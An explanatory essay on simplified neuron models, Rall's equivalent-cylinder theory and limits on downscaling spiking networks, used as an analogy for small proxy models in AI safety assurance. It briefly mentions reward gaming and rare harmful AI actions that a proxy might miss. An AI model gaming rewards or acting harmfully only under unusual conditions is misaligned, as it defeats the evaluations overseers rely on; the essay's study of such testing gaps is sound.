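# What simplified neuron models preserve and lose, and what this says about small proxies for large AI systems

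## Detailed neurons, their cheaper substitutes and the question for AI

A neuron model is a set of equations that describes how a nerve cell turns incoming signals into electrical pulses. A model of one cell may use thousands of coupled equations, or a single equation and a rule. Detailed models take so much computing time that researchers who simulate large circuits often replace them with models that take less. The replacement is called a *surrogate neuron*, and the detailed model whose behaviour it should reproduce is called the *reference model*.

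AI developers also use substitutes when they study a small or simplified network, called a *proxy model*, to predict what a large one will do. In both fields, the worry is that a substitute may match its reference on everything anyone thought to check but differ on something that matters. Neuroscientists can write down both versions of a neuron, run them in the same circuit and see which behaviours the simpler version preserves. How much that experience can teach us about AI proxies depends first on what the simpler neuron leaves out.

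### From synaptic input to spikes

The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt lower than outside. This difference is called the membrane potential. Other neurons connect to the cell at synapses, many of which are on its dendrites, the branching fibres that collect input. When one of these neurons fires, it releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Ions (charged atoms) flow through the channels and shift the potential slightly, upward if the synapse is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory.

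The shifts spread along the dendrites towards the cell body, shrinking and adding together as they go. If the total pushes the potential past a threshold, usually near where the cell body meets the outgoing fibre, the cell produces an action potential, or *spike*. This is a large voltage swing that lasts about a millisecond and travels down the outgoing fibre to the next synapses. Most of the models below differ in how much of this sequence they compute and how much they replace with a rule.

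### The detailed model

The potential varies from place to place in a branching cell, so modellers divide the cell into *compartments*, pieces small enough that the voltage hardly varies within one. *Model Neurons*, a draft chapter from Dayan and Abbott's textbook, describes models with anything from one compartment to thousands. A *biophysically detailed neuron* has many, each with its own membrane equation. With the synaptic current written separately, the equation that Choe gives in *Model Neurons (II)* for compartment number μ in an unbranched stretch is

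$$c_m\frac{dV_\mu}{dt} = -i_m^{\mu} - i_s^{\mu} + \frac{I_e^{\mu}}{A_\mu} + g_{\mu,\mu+1}(V_{\mu+1}-V_\mu) + g_{\mu,\mu-1}(V_{\mu-1}-V_\mu)$$

The left side is the rate at which the voltage $V_\mu$ changes, multiplied by $c_m$, the membrane's capacity to store charge per unit of area. The right side contains the currents that charge or discharge the membrane. The current through the membrane's own channels is $i_m$ and the current through synapses is $i_s$. Both are measured per unit of area and have minus signs because they are defined as positive when they flow outward. $I_e$ is any current an experimenter injects through an electrode, and $A_\mu$ is the compartment's surface area.

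The last two terms are the *axial* current, which flows along the inside of the fibre from one compartment to the next. Each $g$ with two indices is a coupling conductance, which measures how easily current passes between those neighbours. If the neighbouring compartment is at a higher voltage, the term is positive and raises $V_\mu$. University of St Andrews' *Passive Properties* explains that the resistance between two compartments is half the lengthwise resistance of one plus half that of the other. Thick, short compartments therefore couple strongly. At a branch point, the equation gains a term for each extra neighbour. These terms carry a signal from far out on a dendrite to the cell body, where it arrives late and weakened, as it does in tissue.

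The channel current $i_m$ comes from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked it out in 1952 from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. In their model it has three parts:

$$i_m = \bar g_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-E_{Na}) + \bar g_K\,n^4\,(V-E_K) + \bar g_L\,(V-E_L)$$

The subscripts stand for sodium, potassium and a constant leak. Each $\bar g$ is the conductance the membrane would have if every channel of that kind were open. Each $E$ is a reversal potential, the voltage at which the current through those channels stops and changes direction; the *Hodgkin Huxley Cheat Sheet* lists typical values of +60 millivolts for sodium and −77 for potassium. The letters $m$, $h$ and $n$ are gating variables between 0 and 1. Sodium channels open as $m$ rises and shut down again as $h$ falls, while $n$ opens the potassium channels. Writing $z$ for any of the three, each obeys

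$$\tau_z(V)\frac{dz}{dt} = z_\infty(V) - z$$

so that it drifts towards a target value $z_\infty$ at a pace set by the time constant $\tau_z$. Both depend on the voltage, and both come from measurement.

Spikes arise from feedback between the variables in these equations, which contain no explicit rule for a spike or a threshold. A modest rise in $V$ quickly raises $m$, which lets sodium flow in and raises $V$ further. The rising voltage also lowers $h$, which closes the sodium channels, and raises $n$, which lets potassium out. These changes are slower, so the voltage shoots up before they bring it back down. The threshold is the point at which the sodium feedback overcomes the currents that oppose it, and it moves with the cell's recent history because $h$ and $n$ depend on that history.

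Modellers of cortical cells add more channel types, with their own gating variables. Even with only the original three currents, each compartment has four changing quantities, so a cell with 700 compartments needs 2,800 coupled equations.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

The cheapest common substitute follows from the same equation by deletion. Keep one compartment, so that the axial terms vanish. Drop the sodium and potassium currents and keep the leak. What remains is a capacitor with a slow leak, which *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the textbook Neuronal Dynamics, writes in the standard form

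$$\tau_m\frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V_{rest}$ is the resting potential, $I(t)$ is the total input current and $R$ is the membrane resistance. The membrane time constant $\tau_m$, equal to $R$ times the capacitance, is typically around 10 milliseconds. Without the sodium current, the equation cannot produce a spike, so the modeller adds a rule that whenever $V$ reaches a fixed threshold $\vartheta$, the program records a spike and resets $V$ to a lower value.

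One can solve this model with pencil and paper, which is much of its appeal. A brief pulse of input makes the voltage jump, and the jump then fades exponentially. A steady current $I_0$ drives the voltage towards $V_{rest} + R I_0$, and the cell fires repeatedly only if that level lies above threshold. With a reset to the resting value, the time between spikes is

$$T = \tau_m \ln\frac{R I_0}{R I_0-(\vartheta - V_{rest})}$$

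A current half as large again as the minimum gives $T = \tau_m \ln 3$, about 11 milliseconds, or some 90 spikes a second.

The model is a *point neuron*, meaning that it has no dendrites or other spatial structure and all inputs arrive at one place. In the model, two neighbouring synapses on a distant branch therefore have the same effect as two on opposite sides of the cell. In a real dendrite, neighbouring inputs that arrive together can trigger a local spike, which makes their combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects.

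Integrate-and-fire neurons also lose channel kinetics. *Model Neurons* gives an example with a slow calcium channel of the kind found in the thalamus, a relay station in the brain. If the model cell is held well below its resting voltage for a while and then released, it fires a burst of spikes, because the long inhibition has made the calcium channels ready to open. An integrate-and-fire neuron treated the same way returns to rest without firing, because its resting voltage is below threshold. The two models also start firing differently. In the formula above, $T$ grows without limit as the current falls towards the minimum, so the integrate-and-fire neuron's firing rate rises smoothly from zero, whereas the original Hodgkin-Huxley model jumps from silence to a substantial rate. *SuperNeuroMAT* (2026), which presents a simulator built on integrate-and-fire neurons, also lists resonance,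 a heightened response to input at a particular frequency, among the behaviours these neurons cannot replicate.

Omitting spike shape is the easiest simplification to defend. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the textbook's section argues that only their presence and timing can carry information, not their shape. That is reasonable for a cell that signals through spikes alone. The argument doesn't support omitting the dendrites or the slow channels, because they affect when the spikes occur.

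Many models fall between these two extremes. The basic Hodgkin-Huxley model has full channel kinetics but no geometry, so it is itself point-like, as *Neuronal Dynamics* (2014) points out. The Izhikevich model adds one recovery variable to the voltage and can produce bursts, though neither variable corresponds to a particular channel. A surrogate can also be a neural network trained to reproduce the detailed model's voltage, with no simplified physics inside it.

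### What the simplification saves

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, collect estimates of the arithmetic that each model needs.

| Model | What it tracks | Operations per simulated millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | one voltage, with threshold and reset | 4 to 40 |
| Izhikevich | voltage and one recovery variable | 10 to 40 with coarse time steps, hundreds or thousands with fine ones |
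| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | voltage and three gating variables | a few hundred to well over 1,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, many compartments | the same four quantities in every compartment | roughly the line above times the number of compartments |

At a thousand operations per compartment, a cell with 700 compartments needs some 700,000 operations per millisecond, about 20,000 times the top of the integrate-and-fire range and nearly 200,000 times the bottom. Four to five orders of magnitude is therefore a reasonable estimate for a single richly detailed cell. The saving is usually smaller for a whole network, because the synapses must also be simulated and often account for most of the computation. In a whole-brain estimate that includes synapses, Zanichelli and colleagues put a mouse neuron at 0.3 million operations per second for a point model and 4 million for a five-compartment model,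 only about 13 times as many.

Detailed neuron models take a lot of computing time. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports about 500 processor-core hours for one second of activity in detailed cortical models of 30,000 to 50,000 neurons. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a detailed model of the rat's touch cortex takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes. By contrast, an integrate-and-fire model of the entire fruit fly brain, with about a hundred thousand neurons and fifty million synapses, can run on a single graphics processor. Trained surrogates can also save a lot of computing time, but only in large networks. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes one that ran no faster than an ordinary simulator on a single neuron but over 10,000 times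 faster in certain large networks of similar cells.

Advances in hardware have made larger detailed simulations possible. In November 2025 an international team presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate." The same caution applies to every comparison between a surrogate and a reference model, because the comparison measures how well one set of equations reproduces another. If the detailed model has an ion channel wrong, a surrogate that reproduces it perfectly will have the same error.

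### Less in each unit, or fewer units

A modeller short of computing time can simplify each neuron or simulate fewer of them. These choices are independent, and Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on one scale for the share of the brain's neurons they include and another for the accuracy of each neuron. The fly model includes nearly every neuron but almost none of each neuron's internal workings, while the rat model simulates a small patch of cortex in great detail.

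Some models combine detailed neurons with point neurons. Mineault and colleagues describe a model of the mouse's visual cortex with 230,000 neurons, of which about 50,000 are detailed and the rest are point neurons. Models of whole-brain activity reduce the number of simulated units the most. Davison and Appukuttan mention some that use a single equation to represent the collective activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more.

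Simplifying a model's neurons should cause different errors from reducing their number. Simpler neurons lose whatever the missing parts did, such as producing the rebound burst. In a network with fewer neurons, each may be modelled as well as before, but it receives less total input unless the modeller strengthens the remaining connections, and random fluctuations average out less. Swapping the neuron model while keeping the wiring fixed tests for the first kind of error but reveals almost nothing about the second. The distinction matters for AI because developers simplify in both ways.

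### Why AI safety researchers asked about neuron models

The interest began with the idea that brains could serve as models for safe AI. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) proposed building biophysically realistic simulations of a worm, a fly and a fish, with simulated bodies, as platforms for AI research. They suggested adapting existing safety tests to these virtual animals, for instance to see whether some nervous systems are more prone than others to addiction, the animal equivalent of gaming a reward.

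The 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues discusses the more ambitious version, which is to simulate a human brain. The argument is that a detailed enough simulation might have human-like values and judgement, that people could reason about it as they reason about one another, and that its failures might be familiar. The roadmap also acknowledges objections. Aircraft fly without feathers, so copying biology may be a slow route to the goal. Humans are not reliably safe. A copy that gets physical details wrong, or meets inputs unlike those its original met, can behave in ways nobody intended.

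That last objection makes the choice of neuron model a safety question. Mineault and colleagues say the "great computational unknown" of the approach is whether point neurons, such as the integrate-and-fire model, are enough or whether every cell type needs a biophysically realistic model. Researchers have already run networks of point neurons at the scale of the human brain, so if point neurons are enough, the main thing missing is data on how real brains are wired and how their cells behave. If they are not enough, the computation required grows by whatever factor the extra detail demands. Mineault and colleagues recommend trying the simpler models first, on new wiring diagrams as they become available, and then moving to detailed ones.

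The matter was still open a year later, when Zanichelli and colleagues called the choice of essential variables "a strictly empirical question". They cite a view that two to five compartments per neuron suffice in many situations, but note that highly detailed models could need hundreds. They also quote earlier estimates that emulating a human brain would take from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations a second, depending on the detail required. The two documents share authors, including Zanichelli and Arkhipov, so their agreement is not independent.

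The 2025 report draws a distinction that is useful well beyond brains. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs by any means, while an *emulation* matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent one. Similarly, a surrogate neuron fitted to a detailed model's output may match that output through different internal causes, and ordinary inputs will not reveal this. The report therefore calls for tests that go beyond predicting activity and include the response to deliberate disturbance.

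### Three stand-ins for a large AI model

A modern AI model is a network of simple units. Its behaviour depends on its *weights*, often billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Developers and researchers use three main kinds of stand-in that need less computation.

- **A compressed copy of the same network.** The developer takes the trained model and stores its weights with fewer digits, or deletes those that seem to contribute least. This comes closest to putting a surrogate neuron into a fixed circuit, since most of the structure stays and the parts become cruder.
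- **A smaller relative, trained separately.** It has a similar design and similar training data but far fewer weights. Here the developer has cut the number of units, and because training started afresh, no part of the small network need correspond to any given part of the large one.
- **A simplified model of the network's internals.** Researchers train a second, more readable set of components to reproduce the signals inside the large model, and then study those components or put them in place of the originals. The trained surrogate neuron is the nearest biological relative, although speed is its purpose and understanding is the purpose here.

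Whether any of these substitutes is good enough depends on the *observable*, the measured quantity used to compare it with the original, because a substitute can be excellent on one observable and useless on another. The observable might be the average firing rate or the strength of a rhythm for a circuit, and an exam score or the rate of harmful answers for an AI system.

The most important observables here concern *safety-relevant behaviour*, meaning behaviour where a wrong prediction could lead to harm. In a brain circuit, the clearest case is runaway activity, as in an epileptic seizure. The Allen Institute says its mouse cortex model could help answer questions about how seizures spread, and a surrogate that damped the runaway activity would give a falsely reassuring result. The equivalent in an AI system is harmful action, including action that occurs only rarely or only under unusual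 instructions. Mineault and colleagues use *assurance* to mean verifying that an AI system behaves as intended, and a proxy model is one tool for doing this.

Rare behaviour is hard to see in an average. If a large model gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten thousand and its proxy never does, the two agree on the safety of 99.99 per cent of requests, but the proxy misses every dangerous answer the test was meant to find. Similarly, a modeller who checks only firing rates over a long, mostly quiet recording could miss a simplified model's failure to reproduce seizures.

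Using surrogate neurons to learn about AI proxies is reasoning by analogy. Nobody has shown that compressing a language model loses the same things as removing the dendrites from a model of a cortical circuit, and the two kinds of network differ in what their units do and how they acquired their connections. The neuron experiments can suggest where a proxy is likely to fail and which tests would catch the failure. If a surrogate circuit goes wrong only when a drug changes the excitability of its cells, that is a reason to test a compressed language model under conditions its developers did not tune it for. Only running those tests can show how often the language model fails.

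## What mathematics guarantees when neurons or networks are simplified

For a few kinds of simplification, a modeller can prove in advance which observables will be preserved. The proofs depend on conditions that real neurons and working networks often don't meet. The best-known result gives the conditions under which a single unbranched cable can replace a neuron's entire dendritic tree.

### One cable in place of a dendritic tree

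Wilfrid Rall, of the US National Institutes of Health, published an electrical theory of branched dendrites in 1959 and later extended it. The theory is simplest for *passive* membrane, which *Core conductor theory and cable properties of neurons* defines as membrane whose resistance and built-in voltage source stay constant at any voltage across it. *Active* membrane contains channels that open and close as the voltage changes, as in the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

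Suppose that a modeller makes the compartments of a detailed neuron ever shorter and keeps only the leak current. The equations for the separate compartments then merge into the *cable equation*:

$$\lambda^2\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2} = V + \tau\frac{\partial V}{\partial t},\qquad \lambda=\sqrt{\frac{R_m}{R_i}\cdot\frac{d}{4}}$$

Here $V$ is the departure from the resting voltage, $x$ is distance along the cable and $\tau$ is the membrane time constant. The *length constant* $\lambda$ is the distance over which a steady voltage in a very long cable falls to 37 per cent of its initial value. It depends on the cable's diameter $d$, the resistance $R_m$ of a unit area of membrane and the resistivity $R_i$ of the fluid inside. In Rall's example, the length constant is 1 millimetre for a fibre 10 micrometres thick and 3 millimetres for one 90 micrometres thick.

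If we measure distance in length constants instead of millimetres, $\lambda$ drops out and thick and thin cables obey the same equation. They still differ in how much current they draw. For a given voltage at its near end, a long cable draws a current proportional to $d^{3/2}$, because the cross-section contributes $d^2$ and the length constant takes away a factor of $\sqrt d$. Two daughter branches therefore draw exactly as much current as a continuation of their parent would if

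$$d_{parent}^{3/2} = d_1^{3/2} + d_2^{3/2}$$

This is Rall's 3/2 power rule. If it holds at every fork, the whole tree is equivalent, for current injected at the cell body, to a single cylinder with the diameter of the trunk. Some further conditions apply:

- The membrane and the inner fluid have the same electrical properties throughout the tree.
- Every tip lies at the same distance from the trunk, counted in length constants.
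- Every tip ends in the same way, normally with a sealed end.

For example, a trunk 4 micrometres thick can split into two daughters, each 2.52 micrometres thick. If the daughters are 100 micrometres long, the cylinder that replaces them is 126 micrometres long and has the same total membrane area. The daughters need not be equal. Brian 2's *Example*, a script from the neural simulator's documentation, starts with one daughter's diameter, calculates the other's from the 3/2 rule, and then sets the second daughter's length so that both branches span the same number of length constants.

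The cylinder also gives the correct voltage at the cell body when current enters only one branch. Sending a current $I$ into one of two identical daughter branches is the same as sending $I/2$ into both while adding another $I/2$ to one and taking $I/2$ from the other. In a passive tree, the effects of separate currents add. By symmetry, the added and subtracted halves cancel at the fork, so the trunk receives the same current as if the two branches had shared the input equally.

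The cylinder gives the wrong voltage in the branch itself, because the whole current enters one thin cable with a high resistance. *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* explains that synaptic potentials tend to be larger and faster in the dendrite than at the cell body. The cylinder understates that local peak. Even an exact reduction therefore preserves only some observables.

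The theory settled a dispute about motoneurons, the spinal cells that drive muscles. As late as 1964, the physiologist John Eccles held that synapses on the remote parts of a motoneuron's dendrites had virtually no effect. Rall and others found that a cat motoneuron's dendritic tree corresponds approximately to a cylinder only one to two length constants long, short enough for distant synapses to have an effect.

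Even with a passive membrane, a point neuron misses the early, rapid part of the voltage response to a brief pulse of current. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* restates Rall's result that the voltage in a passive cable decays after such a pulse as a sum of infinitely many exponentials. In a sealed cylinder of length $L$, measured in length constants, the slowest exponential has the membrane time constant $\tau$ and the next has time constant $\tau/(1+(\pi/L)^2)$. For $L = 1.5$, Rall's representative figure for a cat motoneuron, the second decays about five times faster than the first, and a point neuron keeps only the first.

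### Where the equivalence fails

*Optimal Current Transfer in Dendrites* states that real dendrites rarely satisfy the 3/2 relationship. *Prediction of Neural Diameter From Morphology to Enable Accurate Simulation* notes only that reconstructed neurons do not always obey the rule and that some dendrites taper between forks. For such cells the cylinder is an approximation, and a modeller has to measure its error.

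Following the 3/2 rule does not guarantee an exact cylinder either. *Impact of Dendritic Size and Dendritic Topology on Burst Firing* used model neurons with all 23 possible branching patterns that end in eight tips. Every segment had the same length and every fork followed the rule. Only the fully symmetrical pattern has all its tips at the same distance from the cell body, so only it meets the conditions for an exact cylinder.

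Goldfinger (2005), in *Rallian "Equivalent" Cylinders Reconsidered*, simulated fibres with a single symmetrical fork alongside their equivalent cylinders. The cylinders misestimated the spread of voltage and the input resistance even in passive fibres, and in active fibres they also underestimated how long a spike took to pass the fork. A simulation that met every condition of the passive theorem could not contradict it, so the discrepancies in passive fibres must come from an unmet condition, a numerical error, or a quantity the theorem doesn't cover, such as voltage at a given physical distance. Some of his results fit the last explanation. Away from the fork, spikes travelled at the same speed in both models when he measured it in length constants per millisecond, but not when he measured it in metres per second. Equivalent cylinders may therefore mislead modellers who need timings or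 voltages at physical locations in a dendrite.

Synaptic input changes a dendrite's electrical properties even without active channels, because open synaptic channels make the membrane leakier. Rall shows that if steady synaptic activity adds a conductance $g$ times the resting one, evenly over the surface, the length constant shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1+g}$ and the time constant by a factor of $1+g$. With $g = 3$, a dendrite that is 1.5 length constants long at rest becomes 3 length constants long and responds four times as fast. A cylinder with the resting values would be wrong for the busy cell. Its accuracy depends on the *operating point*, the conditions of input and excitability around which the modeller fits a surrogate.

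The argument about one-sided input assumed that the effects of separate currents add, which is no longer true with active channels. Two units of current at one tip may start a local spike where one unit at each of two tips would not, but the cylinder represents both as the same input.

The cylinder remains exact for the active tree in one case, when the channels have the same density everywhere and sister branches always receive matching input, so that corresponding points stay at the same voltage. Synapses in a working brain do not fire evenly enough to meet the input condition.

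### How a small error grows when activity feeds back

An error in a single cell can matter much more when the cell's output feeds back to it through a network. The following deliberately crude example illustrates how much more, using numbers that don't come from any experiment.

Let $r$ be the activity of a network above its resting level, and $h$ the input from outside. Let $w$ be the feedback, the amount of activity that each unit of activity produces in the next moment. When the network has settled,

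$$r = wr + h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{h}{1-w}$$

Now replace the neurons with surrogates that respond slightly too weakly, so that $w$ is 3 per cent too low.

| Feedback in the reference network | Reference response | Surrogate response | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.5$ | $2h$ | $1.94h$ | about 3% too small |
| $w = 0.95$ | $20h$ | $12.7h$ | about 36% too small |
| $w = 1.02$ | grows without limit | settles at about $94h$ | wrong kind of behaviour |

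The surrogate neuron is equally good in all three rows, and only the network around it differs. If the surrogate's feedback is too low by a fraction $\varepsilon$, its response is too small by a fraction $\varepsilon w/(1-w+\varepsilon w)$. This error stays near $\varepsilon$ while $1-w$ is large, but becomes serious when $1-w$ shrinks to about the size of $\varepsilon$. For example, if the feedback is 3 per cent too low, the surrogate loses about half of the response at $w = 0.97$. At $w = 1$ the reference network reaches its *critical point*, the setting at which one kind of activity gives way to another. Beyond that point, the error can't be expressed as a percentage.

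Whether this error shows up depends on how the modeller tests the surrogate. In a *one-step test*, the surrogate predicts the next moment from the reference network's true past. At $w = 0.95$ and a true activity of $20h$, it predicts $19.4h$, less than 3 per cent too low. In a *free-running test*, the surrogate predicts from its own earlier outputs, and the error accumulates to 36 per cent.

A short recording could also make a runaway network and a stable one look much alike. At $w = 1.02$, starting from rest, the surrogate is only 13 per cent below the reference after ten steps, but after a hundred steps the reference has reached $312h$ and the surrogate $62h$.

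Feedback can also shrink errors. If the network inhibits itself, $w$ is negative, and the same 3 per cent error at $w = -0.5$ makes the response only 1 per cent too large. Many circuits combine strong excitation with stronger inhibition, so a modeller cannot assume that every small error will grow. But a surrogate with too little excitatory feedback hides an instability. A simplified rat circuit described in a later section on replacing whole circuits was also too stable.

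### How far a network can shrink

A different limit applies when a modeller keeps the neuron model but removes neurons or connections. *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping* (van Albada, Helias and Diesmann, 2015) gives the fullest treatment of this limit. It analyses randomly wired networks of integrate-and-fire neurons and of binary neurons, which are either on or off, in the state typical of cortex, where neurons fire irregularly and almost independently.

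Three numbers describe the size of such a network: the number of neurons $N$, the number of synapses $K$ that each neuron receives, and the strength $J$ of each synapse. Many small, nearly independent inputs add up to something close to Gaussian noise, and the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of that noise determine how often an integrate-and-fire neuron fires. In a single population,

$$\mu = JK\nu + \mu_{ext},\qquad \sigma^2 = J^2K\nu + \sigma^2_{ext}$$

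where $\nu$ is the firing rate multiplied by the membrane time constant, and the terms marked *ext* come from outside the network. If the modeller cuts $K$, adjusting $J$ and the outside input can bring $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ back to their old values, and the mean firing rate returns with them.

Correlations are harder to keep. The *covariance* of two neurons measures how far they rise above and fall below their own averages together, at a given time lag. It depends on the *effective connectivity*, which is approximately $W = SJK$. Here $S$ is the neuron's susceptibility, the change in its output for a small change in its input, so $W$ plays the part that $w$ played in the example above. For a single population of binary neurons without transmission delays, van Albada and colleagues derive the average covariance at time lag $\Delta$ as

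$$c(\Delta) = \frac{a}{N}\left[\frac{e^{-(1-W)\Delta/\tau}}{1-W} - e^{-\Delta/\tau}\right]$$

where $a$ is the variance of a single neuron's activity and $\tau$ is its time constant. The number of neurons $N$ affects only the height of the curve. $W$ affects its shape, because the first term decays with the time constant $\tau/(1-W)$. Sums of exponentials with different decay rates cannot trace the same curve, so each shape belongs to one value of $W$. A modeller who wants to preserve the shape of the correlations must therefore preserve $W$.

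With several populations, $W$ becomes a matrix with one entry for each pair of source and target populations, and the same conclusion holds apart from some special cases. This rules out a common way of shrinking networks, which sets $J$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. That rule keeps $J^2K$ constant, which preserves the variance of the input neurons receive from one another. But if $K$ falls to a quarter of its original value, $J$ only doubles, so the feedback $JK$ falls by half.

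The alternative is to set $J$ in proportion to $1/K$, which keeps the feedback constant. If $K$ falls to a quarter, $J$ then quadruples and so does the variance from inside the network. To hold the total steady, the modeller has to take the same amount of variance out of the external input, and can do so only until none is left. The smallest fraction of its synapses that each neuron can keep is therefore

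$$\kappa_{min} = \frac{\sigma^2_{int}}{\sigma^2_{int}+\sigma^2_{ext}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{int}$ is the variance from inside the full-size network. If half of the variance comes from outside, a modeller can remove half of the synapses. If none does, no synapse can go without a change in mean activity, correlations or both. For one binary network in the paper the limit was 73 per cent of the original synapses. For a model of a patch of cortex with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, it was roughly 90 per cent.

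Simulations agreed with the theory within these limits. In the cortical model, reducing each neuron's synapses to 90 per cent of their original number left the covariances almost unchanged under the $1/K$ rule, whereas the $1/\sqrt K$ rule altered both their size and shape. This was a fairly demanding test, because the model's synaptic strengths and numbers of connections varied widely, which the theory does not assume. Adjusting the outside input was essential. When van Albada and colleagues applied the $1/K$ rule to a binary network without adjusting that input, mean activity rose from 0.16 to 0.23 in the excitatory population and from 0.07 to 0.11 in the inhibitory one.

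They also tested two networks of 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory integrate-and-fire neurons, one firing at about 3 spikes a second and the other at about 30. Halving the synapses under the $1/K$ rule preserved the size and shape of the covariances in both. Halving the neurons as well preserved the shape but doubled the size. A modeller can halve the measured values afterwards to correct them, but the correlations are still doubled while the smaller network runs, which will affect anything in it that responds to correlations, such as learning.

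Getting the effective connectivity wrong can change the kind of activity a network produces, as well as its statistics. In one simulation, the group enlarged a network of inhibitory neurons from 10,000 to 50,000 while keeping the connection probability and the mean and variance of each neuron's total input fixed. Under the $1/K$ rule, the covariances kept their shape. Under the $1/\sqrt K$ rule, the feedback more than doubled, and because inhibition arrived after a delay, the steady activity changed to large oscillations. The theory had predicted this loss of stability, but checking only the average input to each neuron would not have revealed it.

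### Exceptions to the limit

Certain symmetries break the one-to-one link between correlations and effective connectivity. The proof can fail if the matrix $W$ has repeated eigenvalues or a zero eigenvalue, which means some pattern of activity produces no feedback. It can also fail if populations are silent or unconnected, or if their delays and time constants match in particular ways.

van Albada and colleagues built an example with a zero eigenvalue, a network in which excitatory and inhibitory neurons receive connections by the same rule and signals arrive without delay. By changing the balance between the two populations, they removed both neurons and synapses while approximately preserving firing rates and covariances. Even there the freedom ran out. Below a certain size for the excitatory population, the required numbers of neurons and synapses started to rise again, eventually without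 limit.

In binary networks, a modeller can apply the $1/\sqrt K$ rule and still keep both mean activity and covariances, because different combinations of input mean and variance can give the same average activity. Doing so changes $S$. In the paper's example, a network at three-quarters of its original size had neurons about 20 per cent more susceptible to input than before. The smaller network matched the original's mean activity and covariances when running spontaneously, but it would respond more strongly to a new stimulus, so an experimenter would have to disturb the network to find the difference.

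### Fewer neurons, more shared inputs

A modeler could try to avoid the limit on synapses by removing neurons while keeping the number of inputs to each remaining neuron the same. Those inputs then come from a smaller pool, so any two neurons share more of them. If each neuron receives inputs from $K$ neurons chosen at random from $N$, any two share $K^2/N$ inputs on average.

van Albada, Schrader and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of different types of downscaling on a cortical microcircuit model*, used a network of about 80,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, which is roughly 4,000 synapses per neuron. At that size two neurons share about $4{,}000^2/80{,}000 = 200$ inputs, or 5 per cent of what each receives. With a tenth of the neurons and the same number of inputs each, they share about 2,000, which is half. If the sources fired independently and with equal strength, the correlation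 between the two neurons' total inputs would rise from 0.05 to 0.5. Inhibitory feedback in the network cancels much of this common fluctuation, so the real correlation would be lower, but it would still rise.

Cutting $K$ to 400 along with $N$ brings the shared fraction back to 5 per cent (20 common inputs out of 400). But the $1/K$ rule then requires synapses ten times as strong, which multiplies the internal variance by ten. The later calculation, for a slightly altered version of the same circuit, allowed a cut of only about 10 per cent. The 2013 team tried several ways of shrinking the circuit, and each preserved at least one feature of the activity but not all of them.

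Theorists also can't avoid the problem by assuming an infinitely large network, though this often simplifies the equations. Van Albada, Helias and Diesmann (2015) warn in *Limits to the scalability of cortical network models* that correlations shrink so slowly as a network grows that the mechanism producing them in an infinite network may differ from the one in a brain circuit. Their longer paper gives an example in which fluctuations generated inside the network remain the main source of correlation up to about 100 million neurons, well above the 100,000 to 10 million in many real brain networks.

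### Strong nonlinearity and training

Both the cylinder for one-sided input and the correlation theorem assume that responses are proportional to small changes. The network theory also assumes steady average activity, many weak synapses and independent inputs from outside. Under those assumptions it can locate the point at which steady activity becomes unstable, but it does not describe what happens after that. In the worked example, activity at $w = 1.02$ grows without limit. Real neurons cannot fire arbitrarily fast, so a real network might instead settle at a high rate, oscillate, or burst and fall silent. Two neuron models with the same $w$ near rest could differ in which of these occurs.

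A network can also be stable against small disturbances and still switch to another state after a large one. $W$ describes how small fluctuations around one state fade, but not how large a disturbance must be to move the network out of that state. A surrogate could therefore match every mean and correlation of a quiet circuit and still have the wrong threshold for a seizure.

Training raises a separate difficulty. The theorem concerns averages over populations wired at random, and van Albada and colleagues set aside how activity and correlations vary from neuron to neuron. In a trained network that variation may be what carries the function. The example extends to many neurons if $r$ and $h$ become lists of activities and $w$ becomes a matrix of individual connections, here written $A$. A small error $\delta A$ in the connections then changes the settled activity by approximately

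$$\delta r \approx (I-A)^{-1}\,\delta A\,r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The same average error can do little harm or a great deal, depending on which patterns of activity it affects. If one pattern has feedback of 0.5 and another 0.95, a 3 per cent error in the feedback costs 3 per cent of the response for the first and 36 per cent for the second. Population averages do not reveal which pattern the network uses for its task.

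If the network is still learning, the altered correlations change its connections. van Albada and colleagues suggest that a lower learning rate can partly compensate when the correlations have grown but kept their shape. If their shape has changed, the learning rule needs a more complex adjustment, whose effects on individual connections are hard to predict. That adjustment does not apply where learning is fast and depends on the current connection strengths. The theorem applies even less to smaller language models, which have no fixed wiring to rescale.

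Where the mathematics offers no guarantee, the paper recommends simulating networks of several sizes to see how the property of interest changes. It doesn't propose a minimum size for a valid model, but it says researchers should check any result from a shrunken network against a network near natural size.

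## Training a network to imitate a single detailed neuron

No theorem covers a cortical cell with active dendrites and irregular input, but a modeller can still build a surrogate for it from examples. The procedure has three steps:

1. Simulate the detailed cell while spikes arrive at its synapses at random times, and record the input and the resulting voltage every millisecond.
2. Train an artificial neural network on part of the record, adjusting its weights until its output comes close to the detailed cell's.
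3. Test the trained network on random input that was not in the training record.

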